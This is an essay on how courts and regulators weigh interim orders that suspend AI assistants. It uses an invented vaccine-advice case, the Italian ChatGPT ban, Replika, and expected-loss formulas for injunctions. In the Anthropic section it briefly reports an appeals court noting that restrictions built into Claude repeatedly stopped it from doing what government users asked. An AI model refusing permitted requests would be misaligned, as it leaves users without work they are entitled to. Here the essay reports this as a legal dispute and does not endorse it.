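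The parents could adapt this argument. Vaccination rates also fall gradually, and an outbreak can follow once too few people are immune. But the Commission was protecting competition, and the harm it was concerned with was companies losing customers and closing. Infant deaths are much worse, but also harder to connect to one defendant's conduct.

Meta said that excluding these assistants from WhatsApp did little damage because it wasn't a key route to customers, much as the community says its members would have refused the vaccine anyway. OpenAI had reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT through WhatsApp (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*). That doesn't show how many would have reached ChatGPT by another route, but the parents have no figure nearly as helpful.

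The Commission rejected this defence, along with Meta's claims that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fees restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" for the same service, in a statement quoted by the Associated Press (2026). This complaint is partly fair, since the order may shift costs onto others while the case continues. Ribera answered that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January, without any new engineering.

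Like many American judges, she took the status quo to be the position before the dispute, which would favour the parents. She therefore didn't count Meta's fee as part of the status quo, even though it was in place when the Commission acted.

The order lasts until the Commission decides the case or until June 2029 at the latest. The investigation opened in December 2025, and a study that Kirkwood cites found that full investigations of this kind take almost four years on average. At that pace, the order would expire about six months before the final decision, although Ribera hopes to finish in time.

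Meta appealed the WhatsApp order to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May (2026). The data company IMS Health won a similar challenge after the Commission imposed interim measures on it in 2001. Within months a court suspended the measures, finding the legal case seriously open to doubt and the harm not irreparable, and the Commission later withdrew them. The General Court hasn't yet ruled on whether the WhatsApp order was justified, so the order is evidence of how the Commission reasons but not of what EU judges will accept.

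### Speed, evidence and a hearing

| Order | Time taken | What the decision-maker relied on | Hearing before the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | 10 days after the data leak | Apparent breaches of data protection law | None |
| Italy, DeepSeek | 2 days after the first questions | An inadequate reply about data | Written reply only |
| Malaysia, Grok | About a week after the first notice | Continuing misuse and weak safeguards | Written replies only |
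| European Commission, WhatsApp | 6 months after opening the case | Infringement at first sight and irreparable harm | Written replies and an oral hearing |
| Amsterdam court, Grok | 5 weeks after the request | Reasonable doubt about safeguards | Oral hearing |
| San Francisco court, ChatGPT | 3 days after the application | Alleged threats by one user | OpenAI, but not the user |

The fastest and slowest decisions both came from regulators. Speed depended more on the legal test and the hearing than on whether a judge or an official decided. In the WhatsApp case, the European Commission sent Meta its objections in February, received a written reply in March, issued further objections in April and held an oral hearing in May, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026).

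Other competition authorities acted on the same WhatsApp policy sooner than the Commission. Italy and Brazil secured exemptions months earlier. Turkey's authority ordered Meta to admit rivals on the day it opened its full investigation, because it had found "strong indications" of abuse, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*. Kirkwood reports that national authorities in Europe face a lower threshold than the Commission. A claimant's chances therefore depend on which regulator it chooses, as they do with courts.

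Regulators can gather evidence much more easily than the parents can. An authority that can demand the assistant's records could find out how many members asked about measles and what they did next, without the parents having to prove anything first. But the officials who suspect the community may also make the order and later decide whether they were right, whereas a judge would at least not have started the case.

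For the community, a quick appeal matters more after a regulator's order than after a court's. In July 2026 French regulators imposed interim measures on Meta in a dispute over payments to news publishers. *Meta loses appeals against interim measures imposed by French regulators* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in August and lost on 29 October. At that pace, a community that a regulator had wrongly restricted without a hearing would wait about three months for a judge to rule the restriction wrong, a quarter of the time it took to reach judgment in the vaccine case.

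## What does a community lose when its AI is suspended?

A community could lose a great deal or almost nothing in three months without its AI, depending on what its members use it for. The vaccine case is invented, so a real system is a better guide to these losses.

Te Hiku Media is a New Zealand charity that "belongs to and serves Māori", according to *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022). Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, te reo Māori, for a Te Hiku project. *Power to the People?* (2022) reports that they then had to stop companies from obtaining the recordings, and that they insist anything built from them must benefit Māori first. According to *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024), Te Hiku has since built speech recognition and real-time pronunciation feedback, and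 has helped other indigenous groups train their own models.

Searches found no claim that these tools harm anyone, but suppose an outsider made one and a court suspended the tools for a year.

### Which losses can a later judgment repair?

The community would first lose daily services, such as pronunciation feedback for learners and automatic transcription of recordings. A court could make up for most of this by ordering the claimant to pay for teachers and typists, but money can't replace a missed opportunity. *Vavanagi* (2026) presents a platform on which the Hula community of Papua New Guinea, whose language has about 10,000 speakers, collects translations and voice recordings for future language tools. Elders review the contributions. If an order stopped this work for a year and an elder died in the meantime, a later judgment could not recover the corrections she would have made.

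The loss of expression is harder to repair. *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) calls te reo Māori the natural medium through which Māori express their cultural identity, so a tool that helps people speak it also helps them express that identity. A court can't restore a year of lost speech, which is why xAI called its own loss irreparable in Minnesota. Religious practice also depends on timing. A member who wants guidance on mourning when her father dies has little use for it after the trial. Still, during a suspension the clergy can go on preaching and members can read the guide themselves, so they lose much less than they would under a ban on the teaching.

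A suspension also takes a decision away from the community. For Māori, data sovereignty means that anyone who uses Māori data must follow Māori laws and standards, not those of the colonial government, according to *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024). A final judgment can return control and declare that the court should never have taken it, but the community will still have spent the months of the suspension under someone else's decision. An order to disclose data could do more lasting damage than switching off the tools, which would leave Te Hiku's recordings where they are. If a court made Te Hiku give the recordings to an outside expert and someone copied them, Māori could never be sure of regaining control.

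Finally, the community's reputation may suffer. Neighbours who hear that a judge has restricted a congregation's AI may conclude that the congregation is dangerous, even though the judge has not decided that. A later judgment in the community's favour repairs this only in part, because some people who heard about the restriction will never hear about the judgment.

### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

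The best evidence on lost services comes from Italy, where people lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 after the data protection order. Economists could compare Italian programmers with those in countries that kept ChatGPT because programmers leave a public record of their work on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by following more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They measured how the gap between Italians and the others changed from the four working days before the ban to the four after it. The quantity and quality of Italians' code did not change significantly overall, but Italians resolved fewer of the bugs and tasks listed on their projects. Less experienced Italians were about 10% more likely to produce something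 on a given day during the first two working days of the ban, and the effect then shrank. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that they were slow to detect.

A better-known and more alarming figure comes from the first version of this research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). It studied about 8,000 users and reported that Italian output fell by around 50% for two working days before recovering. The figure covers only releases (finished versions of software) by users who listed an employer or other organisation, and the 2024 paper replaces it.

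Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over a longer period. They tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, code review and discussion rose by 9.6%. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to measure the effect because software takes weeks to design, write and test. That could explain why the other study found no overall loss, but it doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree about beginners, whose productivity Bonabi and colleagues found gained most from ChatGPT.

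Losing a general-purpose assistant for a month therefore seems to set programmers back only a little. They had alternatives, including GitHub's own coding assistant, and some Italians looked for ways round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, were 52 points higher on Google's relative index on the first working day than they would otherwise have been, and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of the hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymising network, rose by roughly 9%. Nobody knows how many of these people regained access to ChatGPT.

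A learner of te reo Māori may have no comparable tool to switch to, so the Italian figures could understate her loss. In the vaccine case, members could also get around the suspension. If the assistant runs on an open-weight model, they could copy the model and the guide onto their own computers. The suspension would then protect the babies less than the judge intended, even though the community had lost its official service.

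### Replika and the loss of a companion

Code output is a poor measure of what people lose when an AI they feel close to is suspended. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the American company behind Replika, an AI companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere.

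De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from 24 to 60. Posts containing terms linked to mental health problems rose from 4 out of 3,072 to 63 out of 9,721. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. In 40 of them, the writers connected their sadness to losing their Replika completely, although the app still worked.

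People who post on a forum after an unpopular change aren't typical users, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. When the update made the companion cold and uninterested, the average mourning score was about 51, or 39 if the company let users return to the old version. When the companion stayed the same, offering a way back raised the score from about 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Participants may have misjudged how they would feel about a real loss.

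*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares a change to Replika with OpenAI's update from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but Replika's produced more sadness and more talk of total loss. In both groups, people who described the AI as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health.

Searches found no study of believers who lost a religious assistant, and few members of a congregation would be likely to see one as a partner. But someone who consults it every night could miss it more than a programmer missed ChatGPT. The Replika posts suggest that some users can feel they have lost the whole AI when one function is removed. A judge might soften the loss by explaining which parts would stay the same and when the rest could return.

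### Anthropic and the US Department of War

In March 2026 an American judge found that cutting off an AI was causing irreparable harm, but to the company that supplied it rather than the people who used it.

The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. The department made the designation formal on 3 March under two statutes. *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* (Tannenbaum, 2026) explains that Anthropic had to sue in Washington as well as in California because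 challenges under one of the statutes go to the federal appeal court in Washington.

The government argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Its lawyer told Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco that officials had come to fear the company might subvert their computer systems. An undersecretary said Anthropic had demanded an "operational veto" over lawful military activities, according to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*. Anthropic's lawyer replied that none of this would have happened if the company had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

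Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She found that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, and that the company was suffering irreparable harm. By then Anthropic knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using its technology. Lin also wrote of the threatened loss of billions of dollars in contracts and the damage from being labelled an adversary of the United States (Mayrell, 2026, *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now*).

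The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred the government from enforcing the two directives and the designation at issue, and required Anthropic to post a bond of only $100. The department could still stop buying Claude through ordinary procurement. Judge Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so the government could seek a stay, and the government later appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

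The Washington court reached the opposite interim result in April. Its judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they considered its losses mainly financial. According to Thubron in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, they gave more weight to the military's control of procurement during an active conflict. They left the second designation in force and promised a faster decision.

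Both courts reached final decisions that matched their interim ones. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic and made her injunction permanent. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written too late to explain two of the three actions. Officials assumed in it that Anthropic could still reach its models through a back door once the military had installed them. Anthropic had no such access, and Lin said the company could have "readily dispelled" the mistake if anyone had asked, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also saw a contradiction in the government's continuing talks about using Anthropic's new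 Mythos model for sensitive work.

On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They thought the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the company was considering further review.

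The two courts agreed that a cut-off can do irreparable harm, but gave that harm different weight. A community could rely on Lin's concern about labels, because a reputation for being dangerous can hurt a congregation as well as a company. Her finding of retaliation would help the community less, since parents who sue over measles aren't punishing anyone for criticism. The Washington court discounted Anthropic's loss because it was mostly money. A judge could not discount a congregation's loss of a year of religious guidance for that reason.

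### The case for leaving communities alone

A business or a chess club could suffer many of these losses, but a community can also claim a right to run its own affairs. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends an unusually strong version of that claim in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures a free society as a group of islands, each with its own authority, none of which may impose its morality on the rest. A group's authority comes from each person's freedom to associate and to follow conscience, not from special group rights, and it depends on members being free to leave. On this view, a state shouldn't correct what a congregation's assistant teaches its members merely because officials think the teaching is foolish.

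Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, doubt that reasonable people would ever converge on a single ethics, however long they talked, so they see no one set of values to build into every AI system. They would spread authority among many centres and let communities customise their AI. Their earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), places that customisation within limits set by wider norms and larger actors.

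They accept that a group's norms often affect outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and they count courts among the institutions that let people live together despite such conflicts. They also distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from clashes between worldviews. The vaccine case includes both. People may never agree on whether believers should accept vaccination, but evidence could eventually establish whether the assistant changes how many members get vaccinated.

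The community might answer that standards for deciding what counts as a fact also vary between cultures. A judge may therefore have good reason to hear the community's own experts, but this variation is a poor reason to ignore infections in the next town, because the babies there would be just as ill under either culture's standards.

### Harm to outsiders and harm to members

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. He added that harm, or the probability of harm, doesn't always justify interference. In his example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Newspaper readers have time to think and to hear a reply, as do members who consult the assistant weeks before a vaccination appointment. A mother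 deciding during an outbreak whether to take her child to an emergency clinic that afternoon has much less time.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that protecting a culture often means protecting the power of its men over its women and girls. She wanted anyone negotiating group rights to consult the less powerful members, especially younger women, because the leaders can't be trusted to speak for them. Her objection also weakens Kukathas's reliance on exit, since a girl with little education whose whole family belongs to the group can't easily leave.

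A judge who adds up what the community would lose shouldn't assume that every member would lose the same thing. In the vaccine case, members' own babies probably face the greatest danger from measles, because they live among the people who refuse the vaccine. They didn't choose to belong, and the parents in the next town are suing only for their own children. Kukathas accepts that some groups will treat their members badly, but he argues that a state with the power to prevent this may do worse.

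### Does an accusation suspend a community's autonomy?

If a community's autonomy ends where outsiders are harmed, someone has to decide what happens while a claim of harm is unresolved. If a claim alone were enough to suspend that autonomy, anyone who disliked a community could interrupt its self-government by filing a lawsuit, and autonomy would protect only groups that nobody wanted to restrict. If suspension required a final judgment, protection would come too late for most of the babies in the claim, however strong the evidence.

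Autonomy seems to be a matter of degree, since a community can lose the authority to settle a dispute but keep the freedom to carry on until someone settles it. A serious claim by outsiders should end the community's authority to settle the matter alone, because no group should be the only judge of its own conduct towards people who have no vote in it. The community may also have to appear in court, answer questions and produce some records, which can be costly and intrusive.

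But the claim alone shouldn't end the community's freedom to run the assistant. The parents also need evidence of harm or of a serious risk. Mill's reference to the probability of damage supports acting before proof is complete, but an accusation doesn't establish that damage is probable. The fall in first doses and the five members' statements are at least some evidence that it is. The evidence also has to concern the conduct the order would restrict and the people it would protect, a requirement Texas officials overlooked in 2008.

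### The Yearning for Zion ranch

On 29 March 2008, Texas child protection officials learned of a call to a family violence shelter. The caller said that she was Sarah, a sixteen-year-old living at the Yearning for Zion ranch near Eldorado, and that her adult husband was physically and sexually abusing her. The ranch belonged to the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous sect separate from the mainstream Mormon church.

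Police and child protection officials entered the ranch on the evening of 3 April. They never found Sarah, and investigators later linked the calls to a 33-year-old woman in Colorado who had a history of false reports. The officials did find signs that men had taken underage girls as wives. They reasoned that everyone at the ranch shared a belief system that groomed girls to enter such marriages and boys to become abusers, so they treated the ranch as a single household in which every child was in danger.

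The state removed all 468 children without first getting a court order. After a two-day mass hearing in mid-April, a trial judge left them in state custody, and officials sent them to foster facilities around Texas. Some of those counted as children turned out to be adult women.

Thirty-eight mothers challenged the decision, and on 22 May a Texas appeal court ruled that the state hadn't met the conditions for keeping their children. The state had to show a danger to the children's physical health or safety, an urgent need for immediate removal, and reasonable efforts to avoid removing them. It had evidence that about twenty girls at the ranch had become pregnant as minors, some of them years earlier. But it had no evidence that boys or prepubescent girls were in immediate physical danger, and it hadn't shown that it had tried anything milder. The judges held that the sect's beliefs alone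 did not put children in physical danger.

The Texas Supreme Court agreed on 29 May that the removal was unwarranted. The court said the trial judge could have ordered an alleged abuser out of a child's home or forbidden parents to take children out of the area. Three of the nine justices would have let the state keep the girls who had reached puberty. The children began returning to their parents on 2 June, after about two months.

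Though the call was a hoax, some of the abuse was real. In December 2008 the state reported that twelve girls from the ranch had married between the ages of twelve and fifteen. Several of the sect's men were later convicted. In 2011 a jury convicted its leader, Warren Jeffs, of sexually assaulting two girls he had taken as wives, and he was sentenced to life in prison. Okin's supporters could say that respect for the sect's independence had left those girls unprotected. Kukathas's supporters could answer that the state had taken hundreds of other children from their parents without evidence that those children were in immediate danger.

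Losing an AI is nothing like losing a child, so the ranch is weak evidence of how badly a suspension would hurt. The closer parallel is that the officials inferred a danger to every child from a belief they attributed to the whole community. A judge in the vaccine case would make a similar mistake by restricting the assistant because the community is known to distrust vaccines, without asking what the assistant told members and whether any of them acted on it.

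## How should harm to outsiders be weighed against wrongful interference?

A judge who has some evidence against the assistant, but no proof, risks either wrongly granting interim measures or wrongly refusing them. John Leubsdorf proposed that the judge estimate how much irreparable loss each error would probably cause, and risk the smaller loss. Richard Posner, a federal appeal judge known for applying economics to law, turned this proposal into a formula in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (Posner, 1986). A manufacturer of surgical staplers had tried to drop its distributor, and a trial judge had ordered it to keep to the contract until trial. Posner's court upheld that order by two votes to one.

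### The cheaper mistake

Let P be the chance that the claim is right. Let Hp be the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge wrongly refuses an order, and Hd the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants one.

Refusing is a mistake only if the claim is right, so the expected loss from refusing is P × Hp. Granting is a mistake only if the claim is wrong, which has a probability of 1 − P, so the expected loss from granting is (1 − P) × Hd. The judge should grant the order when refusing would cost more:

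P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Rearranging this gives the chance of winning a claimant needs, P > Hd ÷ (Hp + Hd). The claimant needs a better than even chance if the two harms are equal, but anything above 10% is enough if the claimant's harm is nine times larger. A judge who always requires a better than even chance is therefore, in effect, treating the harms as equal.

In the vaccine case, P is the chance both that the assistant changes what members do and that the law gives the parents a remedy for it. Hp includes the chance that measles reaches the district, because it is an average over everything that might happen in the twelve months if the parents are right.

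### Orders that only partly work

Posner's formula has no term for an order that fails to prevent some of the harm. An order against the assistant would fail in part, because some members will already have absorbed its advice and others may keep using a copy. Let e be the share of the harm that an order would prevent. The judge should then grant the order when

P × e × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

A judge comparing two interim orders has to include the harm that each order would fail to prevent in the expected loss from that order.

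Suppose Hp is 100 units. Suspending the whole assistant would prevent 80% of the harm, but the community would lose 30 units if the claim proved wrong. Blocking only the answers about vaccines would prevent 60% of the harm, and the community would lose 4 units.

If P is 20%, the expected loss with no order is 20 units. Full suspension leaves 4 units of expected harm to the babies and adds 24 units of wrongful interference, for a total of 28. The block leaves 8 units and adds 3.2, for a total of 11.2. At this level of evidence, full suspension is worse than doing nothing, while the block cuts the expected loss by almost half.

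The block is better than doing nothing when P is above about 6%. Full suspension is better than doing nothing when P is above 27%, but it is better than the block only when P is above 57%.

These thresholds depend heavily on whether measles is nearby. If there were none in the region, Hp might be 10 units instead of 100, and the parents would need a P above 40% even for the block. The judge in the earlier example gave them exactly 40%, so the decision would be evenly balanced.

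### What the community loses even if the parents are right

The formula multiplies Hd by 1 − P, so it ignores the defendant's loss if the claim is right. Bray defends this by arguing that such a defendant has lost only what obeying the law requires it to give up. That was reasonable for the staplers, where the order did little more than enforce the disputed contract, but it is not reasonable for full suspension of the assistant. Of the 30 units of loss from suspension, only 4 come from losing the vaccine answers. The other 26 come from losing advice on fasting, mourning and other subjects the parents never complained about, which the community would lose whether the parents are right or wrong.

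The table gives the expected losses in the same invented units. The last column adds those 26 units for the case where the parents are right.

| Chance the claim is right | No order | Block on vaccine answers | Full suspension | Full suspension, counting lawful uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5.8 | 29.5 | 30.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 11.2 | 28 | 33.2 |
| 40% | 40 | 18.4 | 26 | 36.4 |
| 60% | 60 | 25.6 | 24 | 39.6 |
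| 80% | 80 | 32.8 | 22 | 42.8 |

Once the judge counts lawful uses, the block is better than full suspension at every value of P. Suspension always causes 26 more units of loss than the block, and it prevents only 20 more units of harm even if the parents are certainly right.

The block loses this advantage if members can easily get around it. An assistant that refuses to discuss the measles vaccine might still answer a question about how the faithful keep a newborn healthy. If the block prevented only 20% of the harm, full suspension would be better whenever P was above 43%. But members can also evade a suspension by running copies of the assistant at home. If that reduced the share of harm a suspension prevents from 80% to 50%, suspension would be better only if P was above 87%.

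The result also depends on whose harm the judge counts. Posner counts harm to third parties on whichever side it falls. Members' own babies are third parties to the parents' claim, and they probably face the greatest danger. If counting them doubled Hp to 200 units, full suspension would beat the original block above 65%, even after counting lawful uses. The community would object that the judge was protecting members' children from their parents' choices, which no claimant had asked her to do. This is the dispute between Okin and Kukathas again, and the judge has to take a side in it to choose a value for Hp.

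### Guessing the numbers

Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, thought the whole exercise was false precision. She began with Leubsdorf's own example, in which a welfare claimant wants another $20 a month for the five months until judgment. With that money he could buy food in bulk and gain $32 a month in purchasing power, so he has $160 at stake and the agency has $100. Neither could recover the loss afterwards. If he has a 40% chance of being right, refusing the order has an expected cost of $64 and granting it has an expected cost of $60, so he gets the money.

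Mullenix replied that $20 buys $20 worth of groceries, and that the extra $12 reflects only the claimant's own valuation. Without the extra $12, both sides have the same amount at stake, and the claimant loses because his case is weaker. He also loses if the judge puts his chances at 38% instead of 40%, a difference too small for any judge to detect.

She also found that trial judges who adopted the formula had no numbers to put into it. In a 1986 takeover case, a judge said he was reluctant to apply percentages to a lawsuit, called the claimant's case a long shot and refused the injunction. Posner himself could say only that the distributor's threatened loss seemed substantial. Silberman (1987), in *Injunctions by the Numbers*, suspected that the formula was a disguised way for appeal judges to interfere more with trial judges' decisions.

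Mullenix is right that nobody can measure these quantities, but this matters more in some cases than in others. In the welfare example, the answer changes at about 38.5%, which is close to the judge's estimate. In the vaccine case, the block is better than doing nothing at 20%, 40% and 80%, so a judge who can't tell which is right reaches the same answer. If she settles on 40%, she should refuse the block only if its harm to the community were almost ten times what she assumed. The formula is more useful for showing how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the answer than for producing the answer itself.

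This is close to the view of Douglas Laycock, an expert on legal remedies whom Bray quotes. Laycock thinks the variables are ranges of possible developments and can't be single numbers even in theory. He would have judges consider whether a case is strong or weak, and whether there is severe harm, some harm or none.

Mullenix also worried that litigants would win injunctions by exaggerating what they had at stake. In the vaccine case, the community could say that no earthly harm compares with a member's salvation, and the parents could say that their child's life is beyond price. If the judge accepted both valuations, the formula would have an infinite harm on each side and give no answer. She has to look instead at what would actually happen, including how many members use the assistant for religious guidance, what else they could consult and how many babies are too young for the vaccine.

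### Undeserved gains

When a judge wrongly refuses an order, the claimant suffers a loss and the defendant may also make an undeserved gain. *Irreparable Benefits* (Lichtman, 2007) argues that courts should count both. In its example, one laboratory accuses another of infringing its patent on a chemical process. If the judge wrongly lets the rival continue, the patent holder loses part of its lead, while the rival gains months of research it had no right to do and has less reason to look for its own method. If the judge wrongly stops the rival, the patent holder gains months of undeserved protection, which encourages other firms to sue on weak patents.

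Lichtman therefore adds Bd, the defendant's undeserved gain from a wrongful refusal, and Bp, the claimant's undeserved gain from a wrongful grant:

P × (Hp + Bd) > (1 − P) × (Hd + Bp)

If each side could gain as much as it could lose, this reduces to P > 1 − P, and the judge should side with whoever is more likely to win.

This could make a great difference to the parents, depending on why their claim fails. If it fails because the assistant never changed anyone's mind, the block protected nobody, so the parents gained nothing and the threshold stays at about 6%. But the claim could also fail when the assistant does lower vaccination, because the law gives the parents no right against people who offer dangerous advice to others. In that case, the block spared some babies an infection that their parents had no legal power to prevent. If the judge counts this as an undeserved gain of 60 units,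 and puts the community's undeserved gain from a refusal at 4, the threshold rises from 6% to 50%.

Few people would say a court made a mistake because its order kept a baby from catching measles. Lichtman's argument is about incentives, and it is persuasive for patents because a patent exists to reward certain conduct by a certain amount. Part of it also applies to the vaccine case, since orders that are easy to get will encourage weak claims. That is a reason to be careful about granting orders in general, but it doesn't make a child's good health a harm.

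Petty (2007) replies in *The Relative Weight of Irreparable Benefits* that undeserved gains should count for less than undeserved losses. People mind a loss about twice as much as they enjoy an equal gain. In one experiment, researchers gave coffee mugs to some participants and offered to let the others buy them. The typical owner wanted $5.25, and the typical buyer would pay less than $3. If a judge took the two-to-one ratio literally and halved both gains, the parents' threshold would be about 35%, so with a 40% chance they would get the block.

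But it is often unclear whether something is a gain. The parents would say that a child who stays well has only avoided a loss. If the judge agrees, neither Petty's discount nor Lichtman's addition applies.

Lichtman would give the merits the most weight, because judges are better at evaluating a legal case than at measuring irreparable harm. Bray would give the merits less weight. He worries that a judge who predicts the outcome early has seen little of the evidence and may become attached to her prediction. Bray's view fits the vaccine case better, because judges have no special skill in predicting whether the evidence will show that an assistant influenced medical decisions.

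### Comparing infections with self-government

A more basic objection is that no unit measures both a child's life and a people's control over its own affairs. The illustration uses one scale for both, with the vaccine answers worth 4 units and the babies' safety 100. Someone who thinks no such scale exists will consider every later step meaningless.

Leubsdorf replied that courts routinely put a figure on things that have no market price. Juries, for example, set damages for a lost arm. This shows that courts can produce a figure, but not that the figure is right.

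A more convincing argument may be that the judge has to choose anyway, and her choice implies a comparison. Suppose the 100 units stand for one infant's death. A judge who gives the parents a 40% chance and still refuses the block is acting as if a year without vaccine answers were at least 40% as bad as that death. She may be willing to defend that. If she isn't, she has found a problem by writing out the comparison that she might have missed if she had only talked of "balancing".

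Still, a community may value some things that a judge should not trade for any benefit to outsiders. A believer might accept a limit on the assistant but think that no such benefit could justify an order about what the clergy preach. A judge can respect this by first ruling out certain orders and then applying the formula to the rest. The community and the parents would disagree about which orders to rule out, but courts are used to deciding arguments about principles.

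In *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies*, Brooks (2023) objects that doubt about who will win doesn't entitle a court to change the governing law. If the law forbids a judge to weigh certain costs and benefits at trial, he thinks the judge mustn't weigh them before trial either. His example is a US federal rule that would have required many workers to get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take regular tests. The Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022. If the justices had been unsure of the law and relied on the balance of harms, the government's power to impose the rule would have depended for months on their opinion of the policy.

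This objection helps the community if the law protects its religious advice absolutely. A judge who blocked the advice during a year-long case because it seemed dangerous would be suspending that protection. The objection helps much less if the law allows restrictions on advice that causes serious harm and the parties disagree only about whether this advice does. The judge is then uncertain about a fact, and asking which mistake would be worse doesn't change the law.

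### Keeping options open

For Brooks, a preliminary hearing is distinctive because the court will get another chance to decide. He would have judges consider the option value of each choice, meaning the value of being able to change course later. Economists developed this idea for environmental decisions. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a choice between preserving a piece of wilderness and developing it. They showed that if people will know more later, an irreversible development needs larger expected benefits to be justified, because it gives up the chance to act on what they learn, while a decision to preserve the land can easily be reversed.

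An interim order, like a decision to preserve land, can be reversed later. Suppose the claim has a 40% chance of being sound, the harm is spread evenly over the year, and two months of records and interviews would settle whether the assistant influences members. A block for the whole year has an expected loss of 18.4 units. If the judge imposes the block now and lifts it after two months if the claim proves unfounded, the expected loss is 16.4. If she waits two months and imposes the block only if the claim proves sound, it is 20. The best of these options is therefore to protect the babies first and review the order early. Waiting would be even worse if an outbreak began in those two months, because a later order can't stop infections that are already spreading.

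The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for something similar in environmental regulation. He thinks regulators should pay a premium to avoid irreversible or catastrophic harm, and keep their options open while they learn more. He rejects stronger versions of the precautionary principle, which would forbid anything that might be dangerous, because restrictions also carry risks and would therefore be forbidden too.

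The community can also rely on that point, because some of its losses, such as an elder's unrecorded knowledge of the language, may be permanent too. Precaution therefore favours whichever side has more to lose permanently, which won't always be the outsiders. In the vaccine case it favours the parents, as long as the order covers only the vaccine answers.

An order is also harder to lift in practice than in theory, because a judge may stick to her first prediction. Bray suggests that judges ask the parties at the start for milestones that would show whether to end or extend the order. In the vaccine case, one milestone might be when an expert has read a sample of the assistant's conversations.

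### When the alleged harm is enormous

In 2008 and 2009, people went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, said there was no conceivable danger. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), written before any court had reached the merits, examined how an American judge might have handled a request for a preliminary injunction.

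Stopping the collider would have delayed one of the most expensive scientific projects in history and left thousands of people without work. But the end of the world is so much worse that even a tiny chance of it outweighs those harms. A one-in-a-billion chance of eight billion deaths is still eight expected deaths. The claimants would easily win on the balance of hardship, so the decision would depend on whether they had raised a serious question. The judge might have to answer that ten days after the lawsuit began, by reading physics that few physicists outside the field can follow.

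The same thing can happen on a smaller scale with any AI. Suppose a claimant says that the assistant's advice will start a nationwide epidemic, and puts Hp at 100,000 units. Full suspension would then be justified if the chance that he was right exceeded about 1 in 2,700. Almost nobody could show that the chance was lower than that. A claimant with no evidence could therefore get any order he liked by describing a terrible enough harm, and a more far-fetched story would be harder for the community to disprove.

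### One weak claim after another

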